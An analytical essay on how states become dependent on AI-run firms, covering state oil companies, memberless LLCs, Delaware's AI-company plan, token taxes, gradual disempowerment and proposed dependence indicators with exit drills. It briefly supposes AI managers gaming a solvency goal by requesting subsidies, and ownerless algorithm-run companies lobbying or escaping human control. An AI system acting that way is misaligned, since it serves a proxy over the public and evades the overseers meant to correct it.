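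Mexico nationalised its oil industry in 1938. In the 2000s the state oil company, Pemex, provided about a third of the federal government's revenue. The government took so much of Pemex's income that the company had to borrow heavily to invest. Its crude output fell from about 3.4 million barrels a day in 2004 to about 1.7 million in 2019, though low investment explains only part of the fall, because the largest field was also running out. Mexican governments had no private owners to fear in this industry, but it still got too little investment because they depended on its revenue.

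Managers of a state company also know more about it than ministers do. In 1982 the Venezuelan government took more than $5 billion that its oil company, PDVSA, had saved for investment. PDVSA's managers then began buying stakes in refineries in Germany and the United States, saying they wanted secure customers for Venezuela's heavy crude. The economist Bernard Mommer, who later served in Hugo Chávez's government, argued that they also wanted to keep profits out of the government's reach, partly by selling oil at a discount to the company's refineries abroad. If Mommer is right, the managers behaved like owners who expect a tax, even though they didn't own the profits.

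AI managers could make a state company easier to inspect, because the state can record everything they do. Delaware's draft requires the AI manager to document each action in a signed record. But a ministry would need people or other AI systems able to interpret millions of entries.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified another problem, which he called the soft budget constraint. A firm has one if it can expect the state to cover its losses. Using data from around 1980, Kornai and Ágnes Matits compared the profits of Hungarian state firms before and after taxes and subsidies, and found only a weak relationship between the two. The government took money from successful firms and gave it to failing ones, so a manager could gain more by negotiating with the ministry than by cutting costs. Implicit state guarantees have a similar effect on large private banks.

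A state-owned AI company that ran the country's hospitals would probably have a very soft budget constraint, since no minister could let it close. If its developers had trained the AI managers to keep the hospitals solvent, requesting subsidies might be the easiest way to do it.

### Companies without members

In the United States, many small businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners the law calls members. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law lets an LLC carry on without any. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

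1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the system runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can then own property, sign contracts and go to court, and no human inside it has the right to overrule the software. The software does not need to be very capable, but it should be able to hire a lawyer if someone sues the company.

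The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would reject the last step. New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that such definitions are not meant to determine when a company ends, and that New York law lets an LLC continue for a time without members.

A founder could also avoid the dispute by making two LLCs each other's only member and then leaving both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them a little more to vote against everything. The company would have owners on paper, but they could not change anything. Bayern adds that only one state has to permit these arrangements, because states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that registered it.

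LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, since the law cannot imprison software. Companies can easily change where they are registered, and governments compete for the registration fees. LoPucki concludes that this makes it virtually impossible for any single government to stop algorithms from controlling companies. The argument closely resembles the one about American states before 1935, except that states now fear losing registrations instead of factories.

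Delaware illustrates the incentive. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, reports that taxes and fees on registered companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. At a meeting in June 2026, the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Officials also had some prompting from business. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote in April that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent, Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!" Norm Ai, an AI company, leads the partnership developing the plan.

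Other politicians are resisting. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October to ask for documents and warned that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI projects. A federal law would remove the competition between states, as the payroll tax of 1935 did. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. If Bayern is right about how states treat each other's companies, the bill may have little effect on those registered in Delaware.

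Current practice is still far from companies that nobody owns. Delaware's legislature has not yet received the bill, which would allow only a 30-month trial and require each participant to be able to shut down its agent. The bill would also bar one artificial intelligence company from being a member of another, so two of them could not own each other. But the owner may still be another kind of company, so this rule alone does not guarantee that a human ultimately owns the business.

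The financial technology company Meow advertises that, outside Delaware, a business can set up an LLC and a bank account for an AI agent in about fifteen minutes. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* explains that someone must still name an owner and verify their identity. Griffin (2026) describes an agent called Manfred that completed the paperwork for its own company, though a human developer was behind it. A few memberless companies could exist unnoticed, since operating agreements are private and a founder can lie on a form.

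### A firm that reinvests everything

Przeworski and Wallerstein did not consider a firm without owners, but it is easy to extend their model to one. Suppose the firm has assets worth 1,000, earns 10 per cent a year and follows a rule to reinvest all its profits. Their tax on withdrawn profits would raise nothing here, whatever the rate. To give the public any money, the government has to take some that the firm would have invested, for instance with a tax on all profits. The firm then grows more slowly:

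growth rate = return × (1 − tax rate).

| Tax on all profits | Growth per year | Public receives in year 1 | Public receives in year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 6% | 40 | 128 |
| 80% | 2% | 80 | 119 |

The higher tax pays the public more each year for the first 19 years and less after that. Any transfer reduces growth somewhat, whereas the tax in the original model does not.

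The public may still be better off with the ownerless firm. In the original example, the owner invested 60 out of 100, and even an 80 per cent tax gave wage earners only 32. If the government takes 40 from the ownerless firm, investment is still 60 and the public gets all 40. If nobody ever draws on the firm's fast growth, the public benefits only from any better or cheaper products and the wages of whoever still works there.

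An expected tax also affects this firm differently. Owners in the original model avoided the tax by withdrawing their money before it started, but an ownerless firm has nobody to pay the money to. If it can invest only at home, investing 100 still leaves it with 106 after a 40 per cent tax on the gain, so it keeps investing.

Now suppose its rule is to grow as fast as possible after tax, and it could earn 8 per cent after tax abroad. It will build abroad as soon as it expects the 40 per cent tax at home. The government faces the same constraint as it would with a human owner, even though nobody gets richer from the move. A lower tax would also bring the investment back, as it would with a human owner.

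If the rule that governs an AI-run firm's investment takes no account of taxes, the firm invests whatever it has left after tax, in the same places as before. The government then has no reason to fear that a tax will lead the firm to withhold investment or move it elsewhere. A tax still leaves the firm less to invest, so the government has to choose between revenue now and growth later, but it would face the same choice with any investment of its own.

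AI-run firms that disregard taxes when deciding where to operate might not remain common. Suppose two firms start at equal size, and one stays at home and grows by 6 per cent a year while the other moves abroad for lower taxes and grows by 8 per cent. After 20 years the second is 45 per cent larger. Firms that respond to taxes would gradually make up more of the economy, even if no designer intended this. A government could refuse to register a company unless its decision rule disregards taxes, but the company might then register elsewhere.

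Closing this channel also doesn't remove instrumental power. LoPucki points out that an algorithm that controls a company would in effect hold the company's legal rights, including the right to spend money on political campaigns. An ownerless firm that followed a growth rule could therefore lobby for lower taxes.

### Taxing the use of AI

Governments could also tax the use of AI instead of profits. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies usually charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay a percentage of their revenue from these sales in tax.

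The customer's country would collect the tax, so a firm could not avoid it by moving its data centres or recording its profits elsewhere. The tax would also work on a firm that never withdraws profits. The trade-off with growth would remain, though. If the firm raised its prices to cover the tax, its customers would pay, and if it kept prices the same, it would have less to invest.

Collecting the tax would be difficult because tax offices, unlike AI companies, don't know how many tokens the models use. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies, which own the computers, check the reported numbers against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and auditors would examine the model itself only as a last resort. The standard amount is based on Norway's practice of taxing oil at an official price, so that companies gain nothing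 by reporting a low one. This is a sensible answer to the problem Venezuela had with PDVSA, but Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out reliable checks or standard amounts for AI.

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would be even harder to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, which would at least show who could run large models.

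One proposal is to tax only the tokens that final consumers use, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. But this would leave out much of AI-run production. A household would pay tax on its chatbot use, while a car factory run by AI would pay nothing on its tokens. An ordinary sales tax on the cars would tax that factory's output without anyone having to count tokens.

Small countries might not be free to introduce the tax. When European governments taxed digital services, most of which American companies provided, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, and cite the European Union's privacy law as a rule that survived American opposition.

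### A state that needs its people less

Even if a government could tax AI-run production as much as it liked, it might have less reason to spend the money on its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence the state partly by voting and partly because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. If AI systems did this work and their profits funded the government, citizens might still vote, but they would have less of the influence that comes from being needed.

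Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that shows how much of this pressure comes from tax:

highest possible labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxes reduce the work that people do and declare. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40 per cent of income, a government could raise at most 46 per cent of GDP by taxing labour. If capital's share rises to 80 per cent, the maximum falls to 18 per cent of GDP, and at 95 per cent it falls to about 5 per cent. The state would then have to get most of its money from other sources.

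Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. Their governments don't need to tax most people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison but also claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long provided citizens with public jobs and subsidies. The comparison is more useful for understanding political rights than living standards.

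A state's dependence on its people is separate from its dependence on producers, and AI could change them in different directions.

| | The state needs its people's work and taxes | The state hardly needs them |
|---|---|---|
| It needs producers that it does not control | Ireland taxes its workers and a few multinational firms. | A Gulf monarchy in the 1950s lives on royalties from foreign oil companies. |
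| It controls the producers | A socialist government owns factories in which its citizens work. | A government owns the AI systems that do most of the country's work. |

Lindblom's account concerns production with investing owners (the top row), while Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI-run production (the right-hand column). A government that nationalised its AI companies to escape pressure from investors would move from the top row to the bottom, but that would not make it need its citizens again.

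Research on oil gives some idea of how serious this is, though scholars disagree about the results. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil countries may be undemocratic for other reasons, many of which predate their oil wealth. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency to become more authoritarian as resource income grew.

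Jørgen Andersen and Ross then re-examined the evidence and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely, but only since about 1980. They attributed the timing to a change in ownership. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and collected it themselves. If they are right, oil did most to protect authoritarian governments once they no longer had to share the profits with foreign investors. The dispute is not settled, but even Ross's side mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed in power rather than democracies that lost their freedom.

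Norway is the usual counterexample. The state owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits, and the country is as democratic as any. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct investment immediately under the special part of the oil tax, much as in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model.

But Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, more than fifty years before it found much oil. It puts its oil revenue into a fund worth around $2 trillion and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year, which pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget. Norwegians pay for most of the rest through ordinary taxes, so their government still needs them. Norway shows that a democracy can prevent oil money from replacing its taxpayers, but it doesn't show how a government would behave if its citizens had little income to tax. Its example gives some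 support to Irwin and colleagues' advice to tax AI before governments lose their reason to look after their citizens.

Alaska is closer to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and for decades got most of its revenue from oil. It also pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. Two years later he abandoned a failing re-election campaign, and Mike Dunleavy, who had promised larger dividends, won. Alaskans could punish a governor by voting even though they paid the state almost no tax. But they also lived under a federal constitution that no governor could change, and the state still needed teachers and police officers.

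## Indicators of a state's dependence on AI-run production

Officials in Alaska can look up how much of the state's budget comes from oil, but they can't tell from that percentage how long the state could manage if an oil company left, or whether a governor has ever dropped a tax for fear that one would. A government that relied on AI-run production would also need to know how quickly it could replace a supplier, what the supplier would lose by leaving, and which policies officials had given up to keep it.

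### Seven indicators

| Indicator | Formula | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Taxes from AI-run firms / all government revenue | Tax offices know what firms pay, but not which firms are AI-run. |
| Investment and growth | AI-run firms' planned investment not yet under contract / all planned business investment, alongside their net contribution to growth | National accounts cover computers and software. Firms would have to report their contracts. |
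| Essential functions | Essential public functions that would fail within a week without AI / all essential public functions | Surveys cover some industries. Governments would have to compile a register. |
| Replacement time and cost | Months until normal service, and lost work + cost of switching | Estimates exist for a few past cases. Agencies would have to test the rest. |
| Relative loss | (State's first-year loss / its revenue) / (supplier's first-year loss / its sales) | Some company accounts give sales by country. The state's loss needs a separate estimate. |
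| Implicit guarantee | Reduction in interest rate × uninsured debt | Credit ratings exist for banks, and bond prices for some AI companies. |
| Dropped policies | Wanted policies dropped for fear of a reaction / all wanted policies that reached a decision | Interviews and archives cover some cases. Ministries would have to keep a record. |

A higher share of revenue from AI-run firms means the government would have more to replace if those firms stopped paying. But the share can rise even when the firms pay no more than before. If AI-run firms pay 25 and everyone else pays 75, the share is 25 per cent. If other taxpayers then lose work to AI and their payments fall to 50, the share becomes 33 per cent. Tax offices classify companies by industry, so they would need a way to recognise AI-run firms. Identifying them by their very low wage bills would also pick out oil companies and subsidiaries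 that exist to hold patents.

The investment indicator excludes spending under contract because firms can't easily withdraw it in response to a new law. If AI-run firms plan to invest 100 and have signed contracts for 70, the indicator counts only the other 30. A rise in the indicator gives officials more reason to worry about how firms will react. Investment's contribution to growth is a less reliable indicator because it falls to zero once firms stop increasing their investment, even if they are still investing heavily.

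A rise in the third indicator means that an interruption would stop more public services, but the figure depends on how officials divide the work into functions. If a government lists four essential functions and AI runs only the payment of benefits, the indicator is 25 per cent. If officials then list six kinds of benefit separately, AI runs six functions out of nine, or 67 per cent. Weighting each function by the number of people it serves would help, but it would still miss a small system that everything else depends on, such as the one that checks people's identity when they log in.

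The longer a replacement takes, the more damage an interruption can do. Agencies should report replacement time and cost together, because they can often switch faster by paying more. The people who know most about a replacement may exaggerate its difficulty, as German industry did with Russian gas.

A relative loss above 1 means that a break would take a larger share of the state's income than of the supplier's. This can help a government judge who could hold out longer, but it does not predict whether a supplier will leave. Gazprom cut off Germany even though it had no other customers for that gas. A company's own losses may not matter much when a foreign government orders the break.

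An AI company's implicit guarantee may become more valuable because lenders think the state has become more dependent on the company or, as with banks, only because the company looks more likely to fail. Researchers would probably have to estimate the guarantee's value by comparing the company's bond prices with those of similar firms that nobody expects a government to rescue, and close enough matches would be hard to find.

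The last indicator, the share of policies officials want but drop because they fear an AI supplier's reaction, comes closest to measuring structural power but is the easiest to misread. If officials want 20 policies in a year, adopt ten, drop four for ordinary reasons and drop six out of this fear, the indicator is 30 per cent. If nobody proposes anything like those six the next year, it falls to zero, though the state may be just as dependent. A ministry could keep a sealed record of why it dropped each costed proposal and open it after, say, five years, but some officials would then stop writing down their real reasons.

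### How regulators score banks

Governments already have an official way to measure how much the financial system depends on particular banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, first identified a group of globally important banks in November 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The FSB uses a method developed by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Banks on the list must hold extra capital.

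The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* divides importance into five categories and gives each a weight of 20 per cent. The scores in the last column are for an invented bank.

| Category | What supervisors measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, mainly loans and other assets | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 500 |
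| Interconnection | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading | 800, reduced to 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities for trading or sale | 400 |

Each score is the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3 per cent of total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, which is 400 here.

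Banks that score at least 130 go on the list of global systemically important banks, which is divided into brackets 100 points wide. In the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a score of 400 falls in the third bracket, which requires extra capital of 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases.

The substitutability score is limited to 500 because the category was affecting the results more than the Committee had intended. Without the limit, the invented bank would score 460 and move up to the fourth bracket, where the requirement is 2.5 per cent. Copying this limit for AI would be awkward, because a government most needs to identify a supplier that nobody can replace. The category also measures market share, not how long customers would need to find another bank. The Committee reasonably assumes that customers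 would have more trouble replacing a bank with a large share, but market share gives little indication of whether the trouble would last a day or a year.

Another drawback is that a bank's score depends on its share of the total. The sampled banks' total exposures rose from about €74 trillion at the end of 2014 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank that grew by half over that decade would have ended it with almost the same size score. Similarly, if every ministry doubled its use of AI and each supplier kept its market share, a score of this kind would not change.

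The Committee deliberately measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. This avoids the problem with implicit guarantees, whose value depends on both.

### The FSB's indicators for AI

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) proposes similar indicators for AI in finance. It suggests that authorities count the AI systems that come from outside suppliers, the critical services each supplier supports, and the important financial institutions that rely on outside AI for critical operations. An AI service is critical if its failure could seriously threaten a firm's survival, its critical operations or its ability to meet its main legal obligations. To judge how easily a service can be replaced, the FSB proposes comparing the price and performance of rival services, counting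 the competitors, and estimating the cost and time of switching.

The FSB does not add these indicators up. This makes suppliers harder to rank, but it means the FSB does not have to decide how many months of switching time equal ten percentage points of market share.

Authorities have collected much less than the list suggests. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on the use of AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. That is slow, given that companies release new models every few months. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth. The few authorities that asked which systems were critical mostly relied on the firms' own judgement.

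The answers are also hard to compare. When banks buy a model and then modify it, some report it as an outside system and others as an internal one. A bank that wanted to look independent could call the model internal without lying.

The FSB divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, models and applications. Concentration differs between layers. In a 2024 British survey, three cloud companies accounted for about three quarters of financial firms' cloud use. The three most common model suppliers made up 44 per cent of those that firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022. A government that looked only at models would therefore underestimate its dependence on the cloud companies that run them.

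### Britain's rules for critical suppliers

According to HM Treasury (2024), a Bank of England committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies and other suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them directly. A British law passed in 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party". The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee the supplier.

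The first four critical third parties, the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under UK financial regulators' oversight on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The government expects the total, now nine, to stay small.

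None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing. In January a parliamentary committee told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had designated the major cloud providers but only some of the major AI providers.

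Regulators can require designated suppliers to report incidents, assess themselves and test how they would cope with disruptions (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The rules cover only the resilience of services to financial firms, so they do not apply to a supplier's work for hospitals or the tax office. The regulators have not yet decided how to recover the cost of this oversight, and the deadline for comments is 19 January 2027 (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

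Britain also has some of the best figures on dependence on AI suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) summarises the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Highly important systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Outside suppliers' share of highly important systems | 35% | 53% |

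Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all AI systems that are both highly important and from outside suppliers. It fell from 5.6 per cent to 3.7 per cent only because firms had added so many less important systems, so the fall does not show a decline in dependence. Firms reported more highly important systems in 2026 than in 2024, so the number of these from outside suppliers must have risen by at least half.

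The survey also shows why replacement times are hard to collect. A firm that does not know how a system works would struggle to estimate how long replacing it would take, and only 24 per cent of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77 per cent for those they built. Most relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

### Two invented countries

In a hypothetical example, Country A gets 25 per cent of its revenue from AI-run firms but could switch to another AI supplier in two weeks. Country B gets only 8 per cent of its revenue from such firms but would need 18 months to switch. A's supplier earns 20 per cent of its sales in A, while B's earns 3 per cent in B. In both countries, AI-run firms pay no tax during a switch.

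| Measure | A | B | More dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | 25% | 8% | A |
| Time to switch | 2 weeks | 18 months | B |
| Total loss during the switch, as a share of one year's revenue | 1% | 12% | B |
| Relative loss in the first year | 0.05 | 2.7 | B |

The total loss is the revenue share multiplied by the time in years. For A it is 25% × 2/52, or about 1 per cent, and for B it is 8% × 1.5, or 12 per cent. In the first year, B loses 8 per cent of its revenue and its supplier loses 3 per cent of its sales, which gives the ratio of 2.7. A loses about 1 per cent while its supplier loses 20 per cent, so a dispute would hurt A much less.

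Governments like to have a single score. An easy way to produce one, suggested by the Basel method, is to give the more dependent country 100 points on each measure and the other a proportional number. On revenue, A gets 100 and B gets 32, but on switching time A gets 3 and B gets 100, so which country ranks as more dependent overall depends on how the measures are weighted.

| Scoring rule | A | B | More dependent |
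|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 51 | 66 | B |
| 70% on revenue, 30% on time | 71 | 52 | A |
| Equal weights, but 100 points means all revenue or a ten-year switch | 12.7 | 11.5 | A |

With the first scale, A ranks higher whenever revenue has a weight above about 59 per cent. In the last row the weights are equal again, but A still ranks higher because 18 months is a small part of ten years. Choosing the scale is therefore another way of choosing the weights, and readers are less likely to notice it.

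Multiplying revenue by time gives the amount of money lost, so it needs no arbitrary weights. But this measures only the loss if the AI supplier withdraws. If the AI-run firms moved abroad, A's ability to find another supplier would not help. A would lose a quarter of its revenue until other taxpayers replaced it, and B would lose 8 per cent. A is therefore more exposed than B to firms leaving, although B is more exposed to losing its supplier. A single score would hide this difference, so a government should first specify which event it is assessing its exposure to.

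### HSBC, Ireland and Denmark

The bank rescues of 2008 offer a test of these measures. No official list of global systemically important banks existed then, but the 2026 list gives a rough idea of how the banks would have ranked. It has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bracket in 2026 | Refused state capital in 2008 | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | JPMorgan Chase |
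| 3 | HSBC | Citigroup, Bank of America |
| 2 | Barclays | Goldman Sachs |
| 1 | Standard Chartered | Wells Fargo |

The method identifies HSBC as important, and Retail Banker International's *Citi, JPMorgan top regulators list of globally important banks* (2016) reports that HSBC was one bracket higher until 2016. But the method would not have predicted that HSBC could refuse its government's offer. Each of the three lower brackets contains a bank that refused and at least one that accepted, and the bank with the highest score accepted.

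Relative loss is a better indicator, because HSBC depended much less on its home market than Wells Fargo did. Dividing a bank's foreign claims by its total exposures, both of which are in the Basel data, gives a rough version of this measure. The official score adds foreign business to size, so a bank that is very large at home can score the same as one that is very active abroad. Relative loss would still have missed Barclays, which could raise money from investors in the Gulf, so a government would have to check separately whether a firm had another source of money.

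The Basel method would not have helped distinguish Ireland from Denmark. Its main samples have included Danske Bank every year since the end of 2014, but no Irish bank. Irish banks had shrunk by then, but they were small by world standards even before the crisis. The method measures damage to the world economy, so it can leave out a bank that is large enough to ruin a country of a few million people.

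A national version would compare banks' debts with GDP. This ratio would probably have been alarmingly high in both countries, since the Irish and Danish governments each promised support worth more than twice their GDP. It would not have shown that Ireland's rescue would cost so much more, but it is meant to measure dependence, which explains why both governments felt they had to act, not how much they paid. To predict the cost, regulators would have needed to examine the banks' property loans.

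Denmark's guarantee fund is the only difference these indicators might have detected. A register of fallbacks would have listed it, although the fund soon ran out.

### Double counting and gaming

Several of the seven indicators overlap. If an AI company doubles in size, it may pay more tax, invest more and run more public services, so a total score would count its growth three times. Replacement cost is also used to calculate relative loss, and lenders may have considered all of this when they priced the implicit guarantee. A high total could therefore come from one large company or from several separate problems.

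One way to avoid double counting is to choose an event, such as the loss of the main supplier, and count each resulting loss only once. Suppose a government would lose 10 in tax, 6 in public services and 4 in switching costs. The total is 20, provided the 6 excludes the work of tax collectors, since the 10 already includes the effect of losing it. Officials can report the implicit guarantee and the dropped policies separately from this total.

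People also change their behaviour when a score has consequences. Supervisors calculated banks' scores mostly from year-end balance sheets, and banks found that they could shrink just before that date and grow again afterwards. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports Basel Committee research that attributed about half of certain year-end contractions to this practice. In 2024 the Committee considered requiring full-year averages instead. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the Committee lacked robust evidence of such behaviour. The groups had an interest in the answer, since averaging could raise some banks' capital requirements.

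AI suppliers and their customers could use similar tricks. A supplier could divide its contracts among subsidiaries to avoid oversight. Counting "closely connected" suppliers together, as the FSB suggests for measuring concentration, would make this harder. An agency could ask a clerk to approve every decision an AI system makes and then report that people run the service. A clerk who approves 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Agencies might also sign a contract with a second supplier and never test it.

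Some companies might want a higher score, because a supplier that the government had officially called essential could use that label in negotiations, and its lenders might think a government rescue more likely.

### Needing a supplier without obeying it

A government could depend on AI-run firms as heavily as a city depends on water and still set policy freely, if the firms did not respond to policy. A public waterworks that supplies every house whatever the council decides has no influence on the council's taxes. The same would be true of an ownerless firm that invests whatever it has left after tax and ignores taxes when deciding where to build.

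Dependence limits a policy only if somebody can reduce the supply, the policy makes a reduction more likely, and officials expect that effect. The first five indicators mostly measure how much a reduction would hurt, and give little evidence of whether a particular law would cause one. A rule on how AI systems handle medical records, for example, might cost a supplier almost nothing, in which case even a government with no fallback could pass it safely.

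Officials' expectations can also be wrong, as Germany's were about Russian gas, or they can change while the dependence stays the same. British banks, for example, lost influence when officials stopped believing their warnings, and an indicator based on the size of the banking industry would not have shown that loss.

A better test, as in the example of 100 governments, is whether policy changes when dependence changes. Suppose a government has shelved ten rules for AI suppliers, then brings a second supplier into service and adopts six of the rules within a year. If it also adopts two of ten similar rules for suppliers it still cannot replace, having a second supplier probably led it to adopt about four of the six.

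A supplier that a government could replace in a week may still get its way by lobbying or hiring former ministers. This is instrumental power, which none of the first six indicators would detect.

### Exit drills

An agency can find out how long it needs to replace a supplier by running an exit drill, in which it temporarily blocks its main AI system and tries to keep working.

1. It chooses one function and sets a minimum level of service.
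2. It blocks the main system for a fixed period, without telling staff the exact date in advance.
3. It switches to its fallback, which may be another model, human staff or both.
4. It records how long it takes to reach the minimum, how much work remains undone and how many mistakes people make.
5. It reconnects the main system and measures how long the backlog lasts.

Suppose a benefits office normally handles 10,000 claims a day. In a drill with its AI system switched off, it handles 2,000 on the first day, 5,000 on the second, and 8,000 on each of the next three. After five days it has 19,000 unfinished claims. If the AI system can handle 12,000 a day once it is back on, the office catches up in about ten working days.

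The later days are the most informative. A two-day drill would have shown the chaotic start but not that the office levels off at 80 per cent of its normal work. If the supplier really left and the office could not do better than that, the backlog would reach 129,000 claims after 60 working days. A faster start would not be enough, and the office would need more staff or a better fallback.

British financial firms already have to do part of this. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) advises that they will still need to test how they would respond to disruption and consider whether their exit arrangements are adequate. But reviewing a contract takes much less effort than leaving a supplier. Regulators can also require tests of the suppliers, but these show whether a service would recover, not whether customers could do without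 it.

Accidental outages provide some evidence in the meantime. The FSB cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that interruptions to ChatGPT were associated with changes in the volume of share trading, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors were relying on it. However, an outage that ends within hours cannot show what they would do if the service never came back. Investors can also postpone trades more easily than hospitals can postpone emergency care.

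Hospitals should not block a system while patients depend on it. They can instead ask doctors to work through past cases without AI and compare the results, or run the fallback alongside the main system. Both methods are safer than blocking the system but less realistic, because nobody has to cope with a real queue.

Even a realistic drill can make leaving look too easy. Staff who know that the system will return may put off the hardest cases until it does. The second supplier may have enough capacity for one agency but not for the whole government, so several agencies should sometimes hold their drills at the same time. A short drill also cannot show what happens when a model falls a year behind its competitors.

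The results could change the ranking of the two invented countries. A's two-week switching time might be only a promise in a contract. If a drill suggested that A needed six months, its loss during the switch would be 12.5 per cent of a year's revenue, slightly more than B's. B might find that it needed nine months instead of 18, which would halve its loss to 6 per cent.

Governments would have to decide whether to publish such results. If B announced that it could not manage without its supplier for 18 months, the supplier could ask for a higher price. Publishing the results of a successful drill has the opposite effect, because the supplier learns that the government can manage without it. A government could give the full figures to a parliamentary committee in private and publish only whether each agency had held a drill.
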